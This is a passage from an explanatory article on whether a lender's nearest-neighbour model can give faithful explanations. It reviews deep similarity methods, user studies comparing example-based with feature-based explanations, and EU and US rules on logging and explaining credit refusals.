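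| Forest types | 92.7% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

TabR gained between about 3 and 7 percentage points over plain k-NN, enough to match or slightly beat XGBoost. On a separate collection of 43 tasks that other researchers had used to show the strength of trees, it beat XGBoost on 26, tied on 14 and lost on 3. However, it was slower, and training one model on more than three million weather records took over 18 hours. Gorishniy and colleagues cut this to about three hours by freezing the neighbours partway through training.

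They also tried adding new cases to the pool of possible neighbours without retraining, and found this promising on the weather data. In the same way, a lender could remove a disputed loan from the pool immediately. The loan would no longer appear as a neighbour, but the distance would still have been learned partly from it.

ModernNCA's results are similar. Ye and colleagues compared it with other models on 300 datasets, counting a win only if the difference was statistically significant:

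| Compared with | ModernNCA better | No clear difference | ModernNCA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain k-NN | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| XGBoost | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| LightGBM | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| CatBoost | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| TabR | 41% | 36% | 23% |

The first row shows that plain k-NN did at least as well as the network on about a fifth of the datasets. If the lender wants a readable log, it should check whether this is also true for its own loans before giving up a distance people can understand.

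The 300 datasets come from the benchmark in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024), which also found that TabR and ModernNCA performed strongly. Ye helped to build that benchmark, and Erickson and colleagues judged that only 39 of its datasets met their standards for TabArena. TabArena's results are a more independent check. In them, tuned ModernNCA has a rating of 1,404, almost 800 points above tuned k-NN and about level with tuned XGBoost. Tuned CatBoost should beat it roughly three times out of five. Tuning ModernNCA took about 11 times as long as tuning LightGBM, even with a GPU.

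Some of the improvement over k-NN is possible with a readable distance. Ye and colleagues started from the original method, which uses a matrix distance, and changed one thing at a time, testing on 27 classification datasets. They allowed longer embeddings, used a different training procedure and measure of error, and replaced the k-NN vote with the weighted average. These changes kept the matrix distance and improved the method's average rank among six models from 4.40 to 2.96, slightly ahead of an ordinary neural network at 3.00.

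A further test compared a linear layer with a deeper network inside ModernNCA itself. Among four versions, the linear one had an average rank of 2.78 on classification tasks and the deeper one 2.33, where lower is better. When predicting numbers, the ranks were 2.43 and 2.33. The linear version first converts each numerical feature into a list of numbers with a curved function, so it isn't quite a plain matrix distance. But each list depends on only one feature, so the squared distance still splits into a term for each feature and a cross term for each pair, which a lender could log. Ranks don't show how many predictions were better, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from training the distance well and a smaller part from making it deep.

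Newer results give less reason to use the deep version. *TabPack* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.9% for ModernNCA and 86.1% for XGBoost on the churn data, a difference within the variation between runs. Two tabular foundation models reached about 86.6%. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the model of that name had the best average rank among the classical and deep models its makers tested, on 337 datasets from an extended version of the benchmark that Ye and colleagues used.

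These foundation models also compare a new case with the training cases, but they don't produce a list of neighbours. *Grables* (2026) describes the difference as structural. ModernNCA compares whole rows directly. TabPFN has many layers, which alternate between exchanging information among the features of a row and exchanging it among rows for the same feature, so the label of one past applicant may affect the prediction through many other applicants. A lender that chooses ModernNCA gets roughly the accuracy of boosted trees but gives up the readable distance. To get the best accuracy now available, it would also have to give up predicting by a vote among neighbours.

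### Neighbours that don't look alike

With images, people can see whether the neighbours resemble the new case, and often the neighbours don't. A network trained only to predict labels can use any pattern that separates the classes, including patterns people don't notice. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tried to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to people's by training one network on both labels and human judgements of similarity.

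They showed people a reference image with two others and asked which of the two looked more like it. Each answer gives a triplet: the reference $x^r$, the image people judged closer, $x^+$, and the other one, $x^-$. The network then minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)} -\log p(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) \sum_{(x^r, x^+, x^-)} \max\big(0,\ d(x^r, x^+) - d(x^r, x^-) + 1\big)$$

The first part penalises wrong labels. The second works like the penalty on impostors in large margin nearest neighbour, except that people decide which case should be closer. It is zero when $x^-$ is at least 1 farther from the reference than $x^+$. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight.

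The first test of this used drawings of two invented insects, with a computer program standing in for the people. The program was given the nearest example from each class and chose the class of the one it rated as more similar. In one version of the test, it chose correctly 90% of the time with the ordinary embedding and 95% with the new one.

The benefit came from the judgements of similarity, not from any extra information the triplets gave the network about the labels. Liu and colleagues tested this by building triplets from the labels alone, treating any two insects of the same class as more similar than two of different classes. This lowered the figure to 72%. Triplets in which both candidates came from the same class, and which therefore gave no information about the labels, raised it to 96%.

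The main experiments used real people and two sets of images. One had 200 photos of butterflies and moths, for which 80 online workers supplied 4,000 triplets. The other had 3,166 chest X-rays, either normal or showing pneumonia, with 2,000 triplets from 100 workers. Other workers then classified test images with the help of one example from each class. These workers had no medical training and didn't see the network's prediction.

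| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest in each class, ordinary embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest in each class, embedding also trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

On the X-rays, the new embedding raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points over the ordinary one. The ordinary embedding was no better there than picking examples at random, and on the butterflies and moths it was considerably worse. Yet the ordinary networks classified over 97% of the images correctly in both tasks. An embedding can evidently predict very well and still be useless, or even harmful, as a source of examples for people.

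Liu and colleagues also asked people which embedding's nearest same-class example looked more like the image. People chose the new embedding's example 53% of the time for butterflies and moths, and 52% for X-rays, which could easily be chance. The large gain in accuracy therefore probably comes from the contrast between the two examples shown, not from a much closer match within one class.

Liu and colleagues warn against leaving the classifier alone and getting better-looking neighbours from a second model trained only on human judgements. This would be simpler, but the examples would come from a different space from the one behind the prediction, and "it becomes persuasion rather than justification". The lender could do the same thing without a second network. The nearest neighbours in its embedding are A, B and F, but the applicant would find A, B and C more natural, since they are closest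 on income and years. A letter listing A, B and C would look reasonable but would be false, because C had no vote in the prediction.

Liu and colleagues also measured how persuasive a selection of examples can be. When they showed workers the nearest example from the predicted class and the farthest one from the other class, the workers' accuracy with the new embedding rose to 97.8% for butterflies and moths and 90.0% for X-rays. Accuracy rises because the network is usually right. When the network is wrong, the same selection pushes people towards the wrong answer, and the researchers recommend it only for testing embeddings.

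Their approach would be awkward to extend to loans. Most people can say which of two photos looks more like a third, but similarity between applicants is partly a matter of opinion. Liu and colleagues caution that the judgements may reflect the judges' biases. If the judges thought that applicants from the same neighbourhood were alike, the network would learn to place them close together, and the neighbour log would record that bias as a distance.

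### Similar for the wrong reasons

Even neighbours that look right may be close for a bad reason. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the model matched them by colour when it used only their shape.

This becomes serious when the model relies on something irrelevant. Researchers call this reliance a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) found that these effects were widespread in popular image models trained without labels, and that classifiers built on these models lost accuracy when the mix of data changed. Many k-NN systems use embeddings from such models because the models are available ready-made.

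Suppose an embedding groups X-rays by the marks that each hospital's machine prints in the corner. The data come equally from two hospitals. At the first, 80% of the X-rays show pneumonia, and at the second, 20% do. The nearest neighbours of an X-ray from the first hospital will nearly all come from that hospital, and most will show pneumonia, so the classifier predicts pneumonia for everyone at the first hospital and for nobody at the second. It gets 80% right in testing, although it uses no information about the lungs. If half the patients at each hospital later have pneumonia, it gets 50% right.

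Every log entry would be faithful, because it would list the real X-rays that cast the votes. A doctor comparing them with the patient's would see broadly similar lungs, because lungs generally look alike. An auditor who already suspected that the hospital affected the distance could easily check by counting how often the neighbours came from the patient's own hospital, but the logs wouldn't prompt that suspicion.

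Networks designed from the start to use examples have had similar problems. A prototype network compares parts of an image with a small set of learned prototypes, each corresponding to part of a training image, and adds up the similarity scores. A well-known version, which Rudin helped introduce, identifies a bird by the similarity between its head and the head in a training photo. The score is faithful in the same sense as a k-NN vote, because the network uses it to make the prediction.

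In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) questioned whether the two image parts were alike in any sense a person would accept. They showed that imperceptible changes to a photo could make a prototype match a completely different part of the bird, and that ordinary image compression could alter the similarity scores. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) manipulated the prototypes so that a bird classifier's explanations pointed to pictures of cars. They argue that such explanations easily reassure people because people look for the resemblance they have been told is there.

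k-NN is a little harder to abuse in this way, since its neighbours are stored cases and an auditor can check that they exist. But an operator who controls the network can still bring chosen cases close to a given applicant, with far more freedom than somebody who can only adjust one weight per feature. As with feature weights, a published commitment would prevent changes for individual applicants but wouldn't reveal whether the network relied on the wrong things. For that, the auditor could make small changes to an applicant's details that shouldn't matter and see whether the neighbours change.

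### Explaining a similarity score

The main reply to this is that the similarity itself can be explained. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) proposed BiLRP, a method that divides a similarity score among pairs of features, one from each of the two cases being compared.

BiLRP applies when the score is a dot product: multiply the two embeddings number by number and add up the results. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing method, takes one number in an embedding and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the input features. BiLRP does this for both cases and multiplies the shares:

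$$R_{jk} = \sum_m r_j^{(m)}(x)\; r_k^{(m)}(x')$$

Here $r_j^{(m)}(x)$ is feature $j$'s share of the $m$-th number in the embedding of $x$. If the shares add up to the embedding, the pairs' contributions add up to the similarity score.

The lender's embedding has only one number. In the simplest version of the method, the new applicant's 5 divides into +10 from income and −5 from years in the job. F's 7 divides into +16 and −9. Their similarity score is 5 × 7 = 35, which splits as follows:

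| | F's income (+16) | F's years (−9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicant's income (+10)** | +160 | −90 |
| **Applicant's years (−5)** | −80 | +45 |

The lender's k-NN uses distances, but the squared distance between two cases can be computed from dot products. It is the sum of each case's dot product with itself, minus twice their dot product with each other. Combining the three tables this way and dividing each cross term equally between the two features gives +12 for income and −8 for years, which add up to F's squared distance of 4. F's higher income therefore makes F less similar to the applicant, and F's longer time in the job offsets most of that difference, which the log left unclear.

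The same calculation gives a strange answer for C, who has spent exactly as long in their job as the applicant. C's embedding of −1 divides into −56 from income and +55 from years, so the squared distance of 36 splits into +396 for income and −360 for years. Years get a large share because the network treats them differently at C's income. If one instead changed the applicant's income gradually from 5 to 8 and tracked the embedding, the entire distance would come from income. Both splits add up to 36, but only the second would make sense in a letter.

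Researchers have tested these methods mostly on images and text. Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to a standard image network and to a model that compares numerical tables in historical astronomy books. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) uses a different technique, which measures change from a neutral reference text, to divide the similarity of two sentences among pairs of words or word fragments. It reports that a few pairs often account for much of the score. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) extends BiLRP to current language models and uses it to study grammar, comparisons across languages and searches of biomedical text.

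Pairs work well for text, where a reader can see that "doctor" in one sentence matched "physician" in the other. They work less well for a table of loans, because 500 features give 250,000 pairs for each neighbour, and the lender would have to add them up by feature before anyone could read them. The score for one neighbour also doesn't explain why that case got a vote and the next one didn't, which depends on the difference between the two cases' scores.

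These methods look more useful to an auditor than to an applicant. Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find out what their image models relied on. In the two-hospital example, BiLRP could show that the similarity between two X-rays came from the printed marks in the corner. An auditor could see this by inspecting only a few pairs of neighbours, without suspecting the marks beforehand.

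## What people do with neighbours and with feature reasons

Supporters of nearest neighbours, beginning with researchers in case-based reasoning, have long argued that people find past cases easy to understand. Defenders of boosted trees argue the same about feature reasons. Researchers have tested such claims on people since at least 2003, but they haven't all measured the same thing.

Suppose a loan officer receives the lender's k-NN prediction of "repaid" for the new applicant, together with A, B and C and their outcomes. An experiment could measure any of these:

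| Outcome | Question about the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Convincing | Does the officer believe the prediction? |
| Understanding | Can the officer name what the prediction depended on? |
| Predicting the model | Can the officer foresee that the model would refuse someone with an income of 5 and only 3 years in the job? |
| Deciding well | Does the officer lend to people who repay and refuse people who don't? |

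An explanation can succeed at one of these and fail at another. The officer might find A, B and C convincing and still not foresee the refusal at 3 years, because that refusal depends on E, who isn't on the list. If the new applicant is going to default, a convincing explanation does harm.

### Past cases convince people

The earliest evidence favours neighbours. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) built a program that predicted blood-alcohol levels from past cases. Gates and Leake report in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* that 37 people judged how convincing each prediction was when it came with no explanation, with a rule, or with the past case it was based on. They found the cases significantly more convincing than the rules.

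This test was fair in one important respect, because the program based its predictions on the cases it showed. But the alternative was a rule rather than a feature attribution, and most adults know something about drinking. The experiment also measured only whether people found the predictions convincing.

Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, added an explanation of how the past case differed from the new one, and a measure of the system's confidence. When that confidence was low, the program also showed a case that supported the opposite prediction. Only 12 people took part, so the results are tentative. Correct predictions seemed to matter a lot to people's confidence, and notes of caution seemed to reduce it. That is a poor reason to omit the cautions, because people should be less confident in a doubtful prediction.

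In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson ran a larger test on the same subject. Their program predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal limit by finding the most similar of 85 real cases. The 89 participants, mostly young people with a background in science or engineering, each saw 12 predictions, about half of them wrong. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how good and how convincing it was, and on whether they would trust the system in future.

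No format did badly. Adding a table or text about the similarities to the nearest case made no significant difference to the ratings, but adding the nearest case with the opposite outcome lowered them. In the group that entered all the details at once, 58% rated the nearest case alone more convincing on average than the pair, and 15% preferred the pair.

Gates and colleagues count this loss of conviction against showing the opposite case, but half the predictions were wrong, so some of it may have been appropriate. Liu and colleagues, in their work on human judgements of similarity, found that seeing one example from each class could greatly help people classify images. The lender might therefore do well to show D beside A, B and C, even if applicants find the explanation less persuasive.

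Gates and colleagues also suggest that people may be just as satisfied when a program's measure of similarity is opaque. They didn't test this directly, because their program weighted all five features equally. If they're right, the finding is more a concern for auditors than a reassurance for lenders, because applicants might be satisfied with neighbours that a neural network had picked for bad reasons.

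People don't always prefer the nearest case. Gates and Leake describe a 2006 study by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh about whether to admit children to hospital with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. Medical experts, 106 in one part of the study and 14 in another, compared the nearest neighbour with a case chosen as an explanation. They favoured the chosen cases, which lay closer to the boundary between admission and discharge. People did not show this preference when the cases were about blood alcohol.

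Neighbours can also make a model's mistakes look better. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) follows up an experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane in which people judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits, 80% of which were right. A k-NN search, weighted to reflect how the network used the image, supplied similar training images. The paper reports that these images made wrong readings seem more acceptable, but did not change people's opinions of right readings or their overall trust and satisfaction. The images might help someone debugging the network see why it mistook a 7 for a 2, but they could also lead someone relying on the network to accept a wrong reading.

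### Understanding a decision and predicting the next one

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, separated these outcomes better than most. They asked healthy people to imagine having type 1 diabetes and to choose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, with advice from a fictitious computer system. One group saw rules, such as the temperature at which the advice would change. Another saw two past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where different advice had been right. A third saw no explanation.

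In their first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations and then faced 30 new ones:

| Measure | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the factor that decided the advice | Better than no explanation | No clear difference |
| Predicting the advice in a new situation | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Feeling that they understood the system | Higher than with no explanation | No clear difference |

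Rules helped to a limited extent. Even without an explanation, people could name the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. How well people thought they understood the system did not correlate significantly with their performance on either of the other measures.

The design of the comparison also favoured rules, because the adviser itself followed fixed rules. People shown a rule could read what the adviser had done, while people shown examples had to work it out. With a k-NN classifier, the examples would show the actual computation and a rule would only summarise it. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote all the explanations by hand, and they note that people may need more than 18 situations to learn from examples.

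*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Most of the methods gave no clear benefit. LIME did help with tables of data. It explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to altered versions of the input and reporting the weight of each feature. A method based on prototypes helped people predict how changing the input would change the output. The LIME result gives feature reasons some support on the lender's kind of data, but neither result settles the matter for the lender. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

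*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared neighbours with feature reasons on a much larger scale. In the study, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then again after seeing the model's. The five conditions were no explanation, the general importance of each feature, each feature's contribution to the prediction, nearest neighbours, and counterfactuals.

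The explanations were meant to improve people's understanding of the model, show them when it was uncertain, and help them trust it only when it deserved trust. The results depended heavily on the subject. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. The later, fuller *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which covers three experiments and two types of model, reports that many explanations achieved none of the three aims when people knew little about the subject. When people knew more, feature contributions achieved more of the aims than the other explanations, even for a complex model.

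That is the best evidence here in favour of boosted trees. Most people have some idea of how income and job history affect a loan decision, so the lending task is probably closer to the reoffending task than to the forest one. However, the explanations came from methods that work with any model, so the neighbours were chosen post hoc and had not voted on the predictions. People might have learned more about the model from neighbours that determined its predictions.

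Testing whether people understand an AI can't replace testing the decisions they make with its help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared artificial tasks, such as predicting the AI's answer, with the decisions the AI was meant to help people make. Neither people's results on the artificial tasks nor their opinions of the explanations predicted how well they did on the real decisions.

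### Following advice and deciding well

In the second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, another 45 people used an adviser that was right two-thirds of the time, and learned during practice that it made mistakes. Those who saw rules or examples followed the advice more often than those who saw neither, but didn't make significantly more correct decisions. The evidence that explanations persuaded people was much stronger for examples than for rules. The result for rules only just reached statistical significance, after the researchers excluded one person who had followed the advice a third of the time.

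Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes from tables of personal details and classifying short biographies. Feature explanations didn't improve decisions and made people follow more of the AI's mistakes. Examples reduced this over-reliance, and people who saw them did better than either people or the AI alone.

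The study had 26 participants, mostly highly educated and experienced with machine learning, so its figures are weak evidence. The recordings are more useful because they suggest why examples helped. People overruled the AI when they had a strong opinion about the answer, when they disagreed with how it treated a feature, or when they saw signs that it was unreliable. Examples left people freer to form their own opinion. They also showed the true answer and the AI's prediction for two similar training cases, so people could see whether the AI had got those cases wrong.

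A neighbour log contains the true outcomes but not the model's record on those same cases. The lender could easily add it by removing each voter in turn and predicting its outcome from the other five loans, with k = 3:

| Voter | Outcome | Prediction from the other five loans |
|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | defaulted |
| B | repaid | repaid |
| C | defaulted | repaid |

The model misclassifies two of the three neighbours that voted. This column would give a loan officer a good reason to doubt the prediction for the new applicant, which the two-to-one vote doesn't. The column is as faithful as the vote because it comes from the same classifier with one case removed.

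Chen and colleagues note that the wider evidence is mixed. They read Wang and Yin's results as showing that neighbours did worse than feature explanations at getting people to rely on a model only when they should, while other studies found that examples helped people spot errors. Differences in the data and the kind of example may explain some of the disagreement.

Explaining by neighbours seems to work best for images. *Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy* tested 320 ordinary users and 11 experts on photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. They judged whether the AI's label was right, using either a heat map of the important parts of the image or three similar training images. The similar images were generally more useful. However, people can compare photographs at a glance, while rows of financial details take more work to compare.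 Much also depends on which neighbours people see, as Liu and colleagues showed.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) uses feature attributions to choose neighbours that are typical of their class, instead of simply taking the nearest. Non-experts judged predictions more accurately with these neighbours than with the nearest ones, especially when the prediction was wrong, and took 12.9 seconds on average instead of 15.7. Their trust and satisfaction didn't change. With a k-NN classifier, the chosen neighbours may not be the ones that voted on the prediction, so the log would still need to record the ones that did.

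### Eight loan requests

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) report the experiment closest to the lender's situation. After eight practice requests with feedback, they asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests and paid a small bonus for each correct decision. Most participants knew little about lending. The AI was a random forest of 100 trees, trained on a public dataset of 614 requests with eleven features.

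There were six conditions, with about 48 people in each:

| Condition | What people saw besides the request |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| AI only | The forest's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in testing |
| Examples | The same, plus the three nearest past requests |
| Features | The same, plus a bar chart of SHAP values |
| Rules | The same, plus an if-then rule that nearly always gives that prediction |
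| Counterfactuals | The same, plus three altered requests to show what would change the prediction |

Cau and Spano found neighbours in the training data by Euclidean distance on standardised features, and highlighted the values that differed from the new request. They showed the forest's prediction for each neighbour instead of the true answer, so people couldn't see whether the forest had been wrong about similar requests. Being able to see this was one of the things that helped in the study by Chen and colleagues.

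Cau and Spano expected feature explanations to give the most accurate decisions. Compared with having no AI, feature explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.4, and counterfactuals by about 1.5. Neither result met the threshold the researchers had set in advance, a p-value below 0.01, which they chose because they were testing several hypotheses. The p-values were 0.035 for features and 0.015 for counterfactuals.

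Examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, how often people agreed with the AI, or how hard they found the task. This is striking because the examples looked almost the same on screen as the counterfactuals. Eleven people said the examples were easy to understand or a quick way to compare applications, and eleven said they lacked detail or were hard to trust fully.

Finding no effect isn't strong evidence that examples are useless. With 48 people per condition making eight decisions each, and a significance threshold of 0.01, an experiment would reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points but could easily miss one of 5 points.

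The claim that counterfactuals raised accuracy comes from a later, unplanned analysis that separated the requests the forest got right from those it got wrong. Counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the forest was wrong and left them almost unchanged when it was right. These figures fit better with people rejecting more of the forest's mistakes than with Cau and Spano's description of counterfactuals as encouraging people to follow correct predictions. Following a correct prediction means deciding correctly, and the odds of that hardly changed.

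That would be an excellent result if another experiment confirmed it. It would also be another case where people's opinions didn't match their performance, because they found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the feature explanations.

The forest's confidence made a bigger difference than any explanation. These are the shares of people who decided correctly, averaged over the five conditions in which they saw the forest's prediction:

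| The forest's prediction | Number of requests | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 28% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 21% |

Overall, these people got 52% of the requests right. The forest got five out of eight, or 62.5%, so on average they would have done better by copying it. Cau and Spano had deliberately included more of its mistakes than usual, but truthfully told people that it was 83% accurate in testing. People in this position have little reason to examine three past requests with eleven features each when they can see the forest's confidence as a single number.

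### Whether the neighbours made the prediction

Many of these experiments tested explanation by example without testing a neighbour log:

| Study | What made the prediction | Did the cases shown produce it? | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Past cases | Yes | Convincing |
| Nugent and colleagues | Past cases | Yes | Confidence |
| Gates and colleagues | The nearest past case | Yes | Ratings, including trust |
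| van der Waa and colleagues | Fixed rules | No | All four, in two experiments |
| *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* | Two other types of model | No | Understanding and trust |
| Chen and colleagues | A separate AI model | No | Deciding well |
| Cau and Spano | A random forest | No | Deciding well |

In the studies where the cases shown had produced the prediction, people only gave their opinions. The studies that measured decisions used examples unrelated to how the model reached its answer. So none of these studies shows whether reading the cases that produced a prediction helps people decide.

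This gap matters because post-hoc neighbours can contradict the prediction, as A, B and C do when the lender's boosted model predicts "defaulted". An officer might take this to mean the model is wrong, or might be confused. In the k-NN model, most of the listed cases always match the prediction, because their majority outcome decides it. This makes the log more coherent, but perhaps also more persuasive when the prediction is wrong.

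The most recent work is relevant to the letter a lender might send, but it compares feature explanations with one another, not with neighbours. *CoAX* (2026) studies how people interpret feature attributions for XGBoost and neural networks, using tables with only five features. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) turns TreeSHAP values into sentences and has people rate them to compare two ways of choosing the features.

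### A direct test against boosted trees

A direct test would train both models on the same loans and explain each in both ways:

| | Past cases | Feature reasons |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | The cases that voted | Shares of the distance comparison, as Bley and colleagues compute them |
| Boosted trees | The cases with the largest training-example weights | TreeSHAP values |

The lender is choosing between the top-left and bottom-right combinations, but a study would need the other two to find the cause of any difference. If people did better with past cases whichever model made the prediction, the benefit would come from the form of the explanation. If past cases helped only with k-NN, the benefit would depend on those cases having produced the prediction. The study would also need a group for each model that saw its predictions without an explanation.

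Boosted trees are usually more accurate than k-NN, so people might make better decisions with them because of their predictions rather than their explanations. To separate the two effects, the researchers could first use only applicants for whom both models give the same prediction, including some for whom both are wrong. They could then repeat the experiment with a random sample of applicants to see whether better explanations make up for k-NN's extra mistakes.

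The experiment would have to be large. If an explanation raised the share of correct decisions from 50% to 55%, researchers would need roughly 1,560 decisions per condition, or 195 people making eight each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of 0.05. Six conditions would take about 1,170 people, and somewhat more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be alike. This is ambitious but possible, given that 782 people made 32 predictions each in Wang and Yin's reoffending task.

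Participants' knowledge would have to vary too. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) did this with images by having the same 96 people judge readings of both familiar digits and unfamiliar ones from Kannada, an Indian script. A study of loans could compare experienced loan officers with people who have only applied for loans.

To measure whether people can predict the model's output, the researchers could change an applicant's income or years in the job and ask people what the new prediction would be. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) used a simpler test with images, in which 149 people predicted a classifier's answers from either the image alone or the image with its four nearest neighbours. For loans, the altered applicants should include some just across the decision boundary, such as the one with 3 years in the job, because a list of the voting neighbours is least informative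 there.

None of the experiments described here asked people to contest a decision, which is what a rejected applicant would want to do. Researchers could test this by planting errors, with the wrong income for the applicant in some files and the wrong outcome for a past loan in others. Feature reasons would probably help applicants find the first kind of error, since they know their own income. Only someone with access to the past loans could find the second kind, because an applicant who saw that B had repaid couldn't check whether that was true. Someone with that access could use a neighbour log to decide which loans to check first.

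## Keeping and disclosing the log: legal duties and privacy

An applicant who wanted to check whether B repaid would have to see B's records, and B might object. Lenders have legal duties to keep records and explain refusals, but they also have duties to the past applicants whose details are in a neighbour log.

### What a lender has to record

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Four of its articles are relevant to the lender's log. Under the act, a provider develops a system and a deployer uses it, so a lender that builds its own model is both.

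| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Applies to credit from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain individual decisions on request | 2 August 2026, but see below |

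Article 12 doesn't mention neighbours or any other method of prediction. The logs have to help people spot risks and major changes to the system and monitor it in use, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 12*. The act requires logs to record the reference database and the input behind each search only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft guide, lists these as minimum fields for any high-risk system. They would suit a neighbour log very well, but a boosted model's input, version and score would probably satisfy Article 12 as well as a list of neighbours would.

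All four articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, available on EUR-Lex, that postponed the first three but not Article 86, so Article 86 formally applies already. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it yet.

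The amending law also exempts most systems already in use by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that starts using k-NN before then might never come under these rules. Adding new loans to the data probably wouldn't count as a design change, but replacing Euclidean distance with a neural network probably would.

### What applicants have a right to know

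The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. The main ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the information she got suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get the formula, the value assigned to each of her details, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

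The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might suffice to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

It also ruled that when an explanation contains other people's data, the company must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever there is a trade secret.

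Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that this right doesn't. It lets people ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were (European Commission, *Article 86*). It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the decision with a model's help. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

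American law is more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the principal reasons and rejects answers such as "you failed to reach our qualifying score". Its sample form includes "length of employment" as a reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the requirement to give specific reasons remains because it is in the act itself.

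### A list of people isn't a reason

We need an example of a refusal to test the neighbour log against these rules. The lender refuses the new applicant if its k-NN model counts years in the job three times as much as income, because the three nearest neighbours are then A, who repaid, and C and D, who defaulted.

Years in the job decided the prediction, because B's two extra years put B too far from the applicant to vote. An applicant who saw the list of voters would have no reason to suspect this. All three voters have exactly 5 years in the job, as the applicant does, but C earns more than the applicant, while A and D earn less.

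The lender can still give a proper reason, but it has to work one out from more than the list. Bley and colleagues' attribution correctly identifies years in the job. A counterfactual is even more useful:

- With more than about 5.6 years in the job, the applicant would be closer to B than to D, and B's vote would get them the loan.
- With an income above 7.5, the same thing would happen.

The letter could say, in whole numbers, that 6 years in the job instead of 5, or an income of 8 instead of 5, would have changed the result. This is close to what the court suggested, and it names nobody else.

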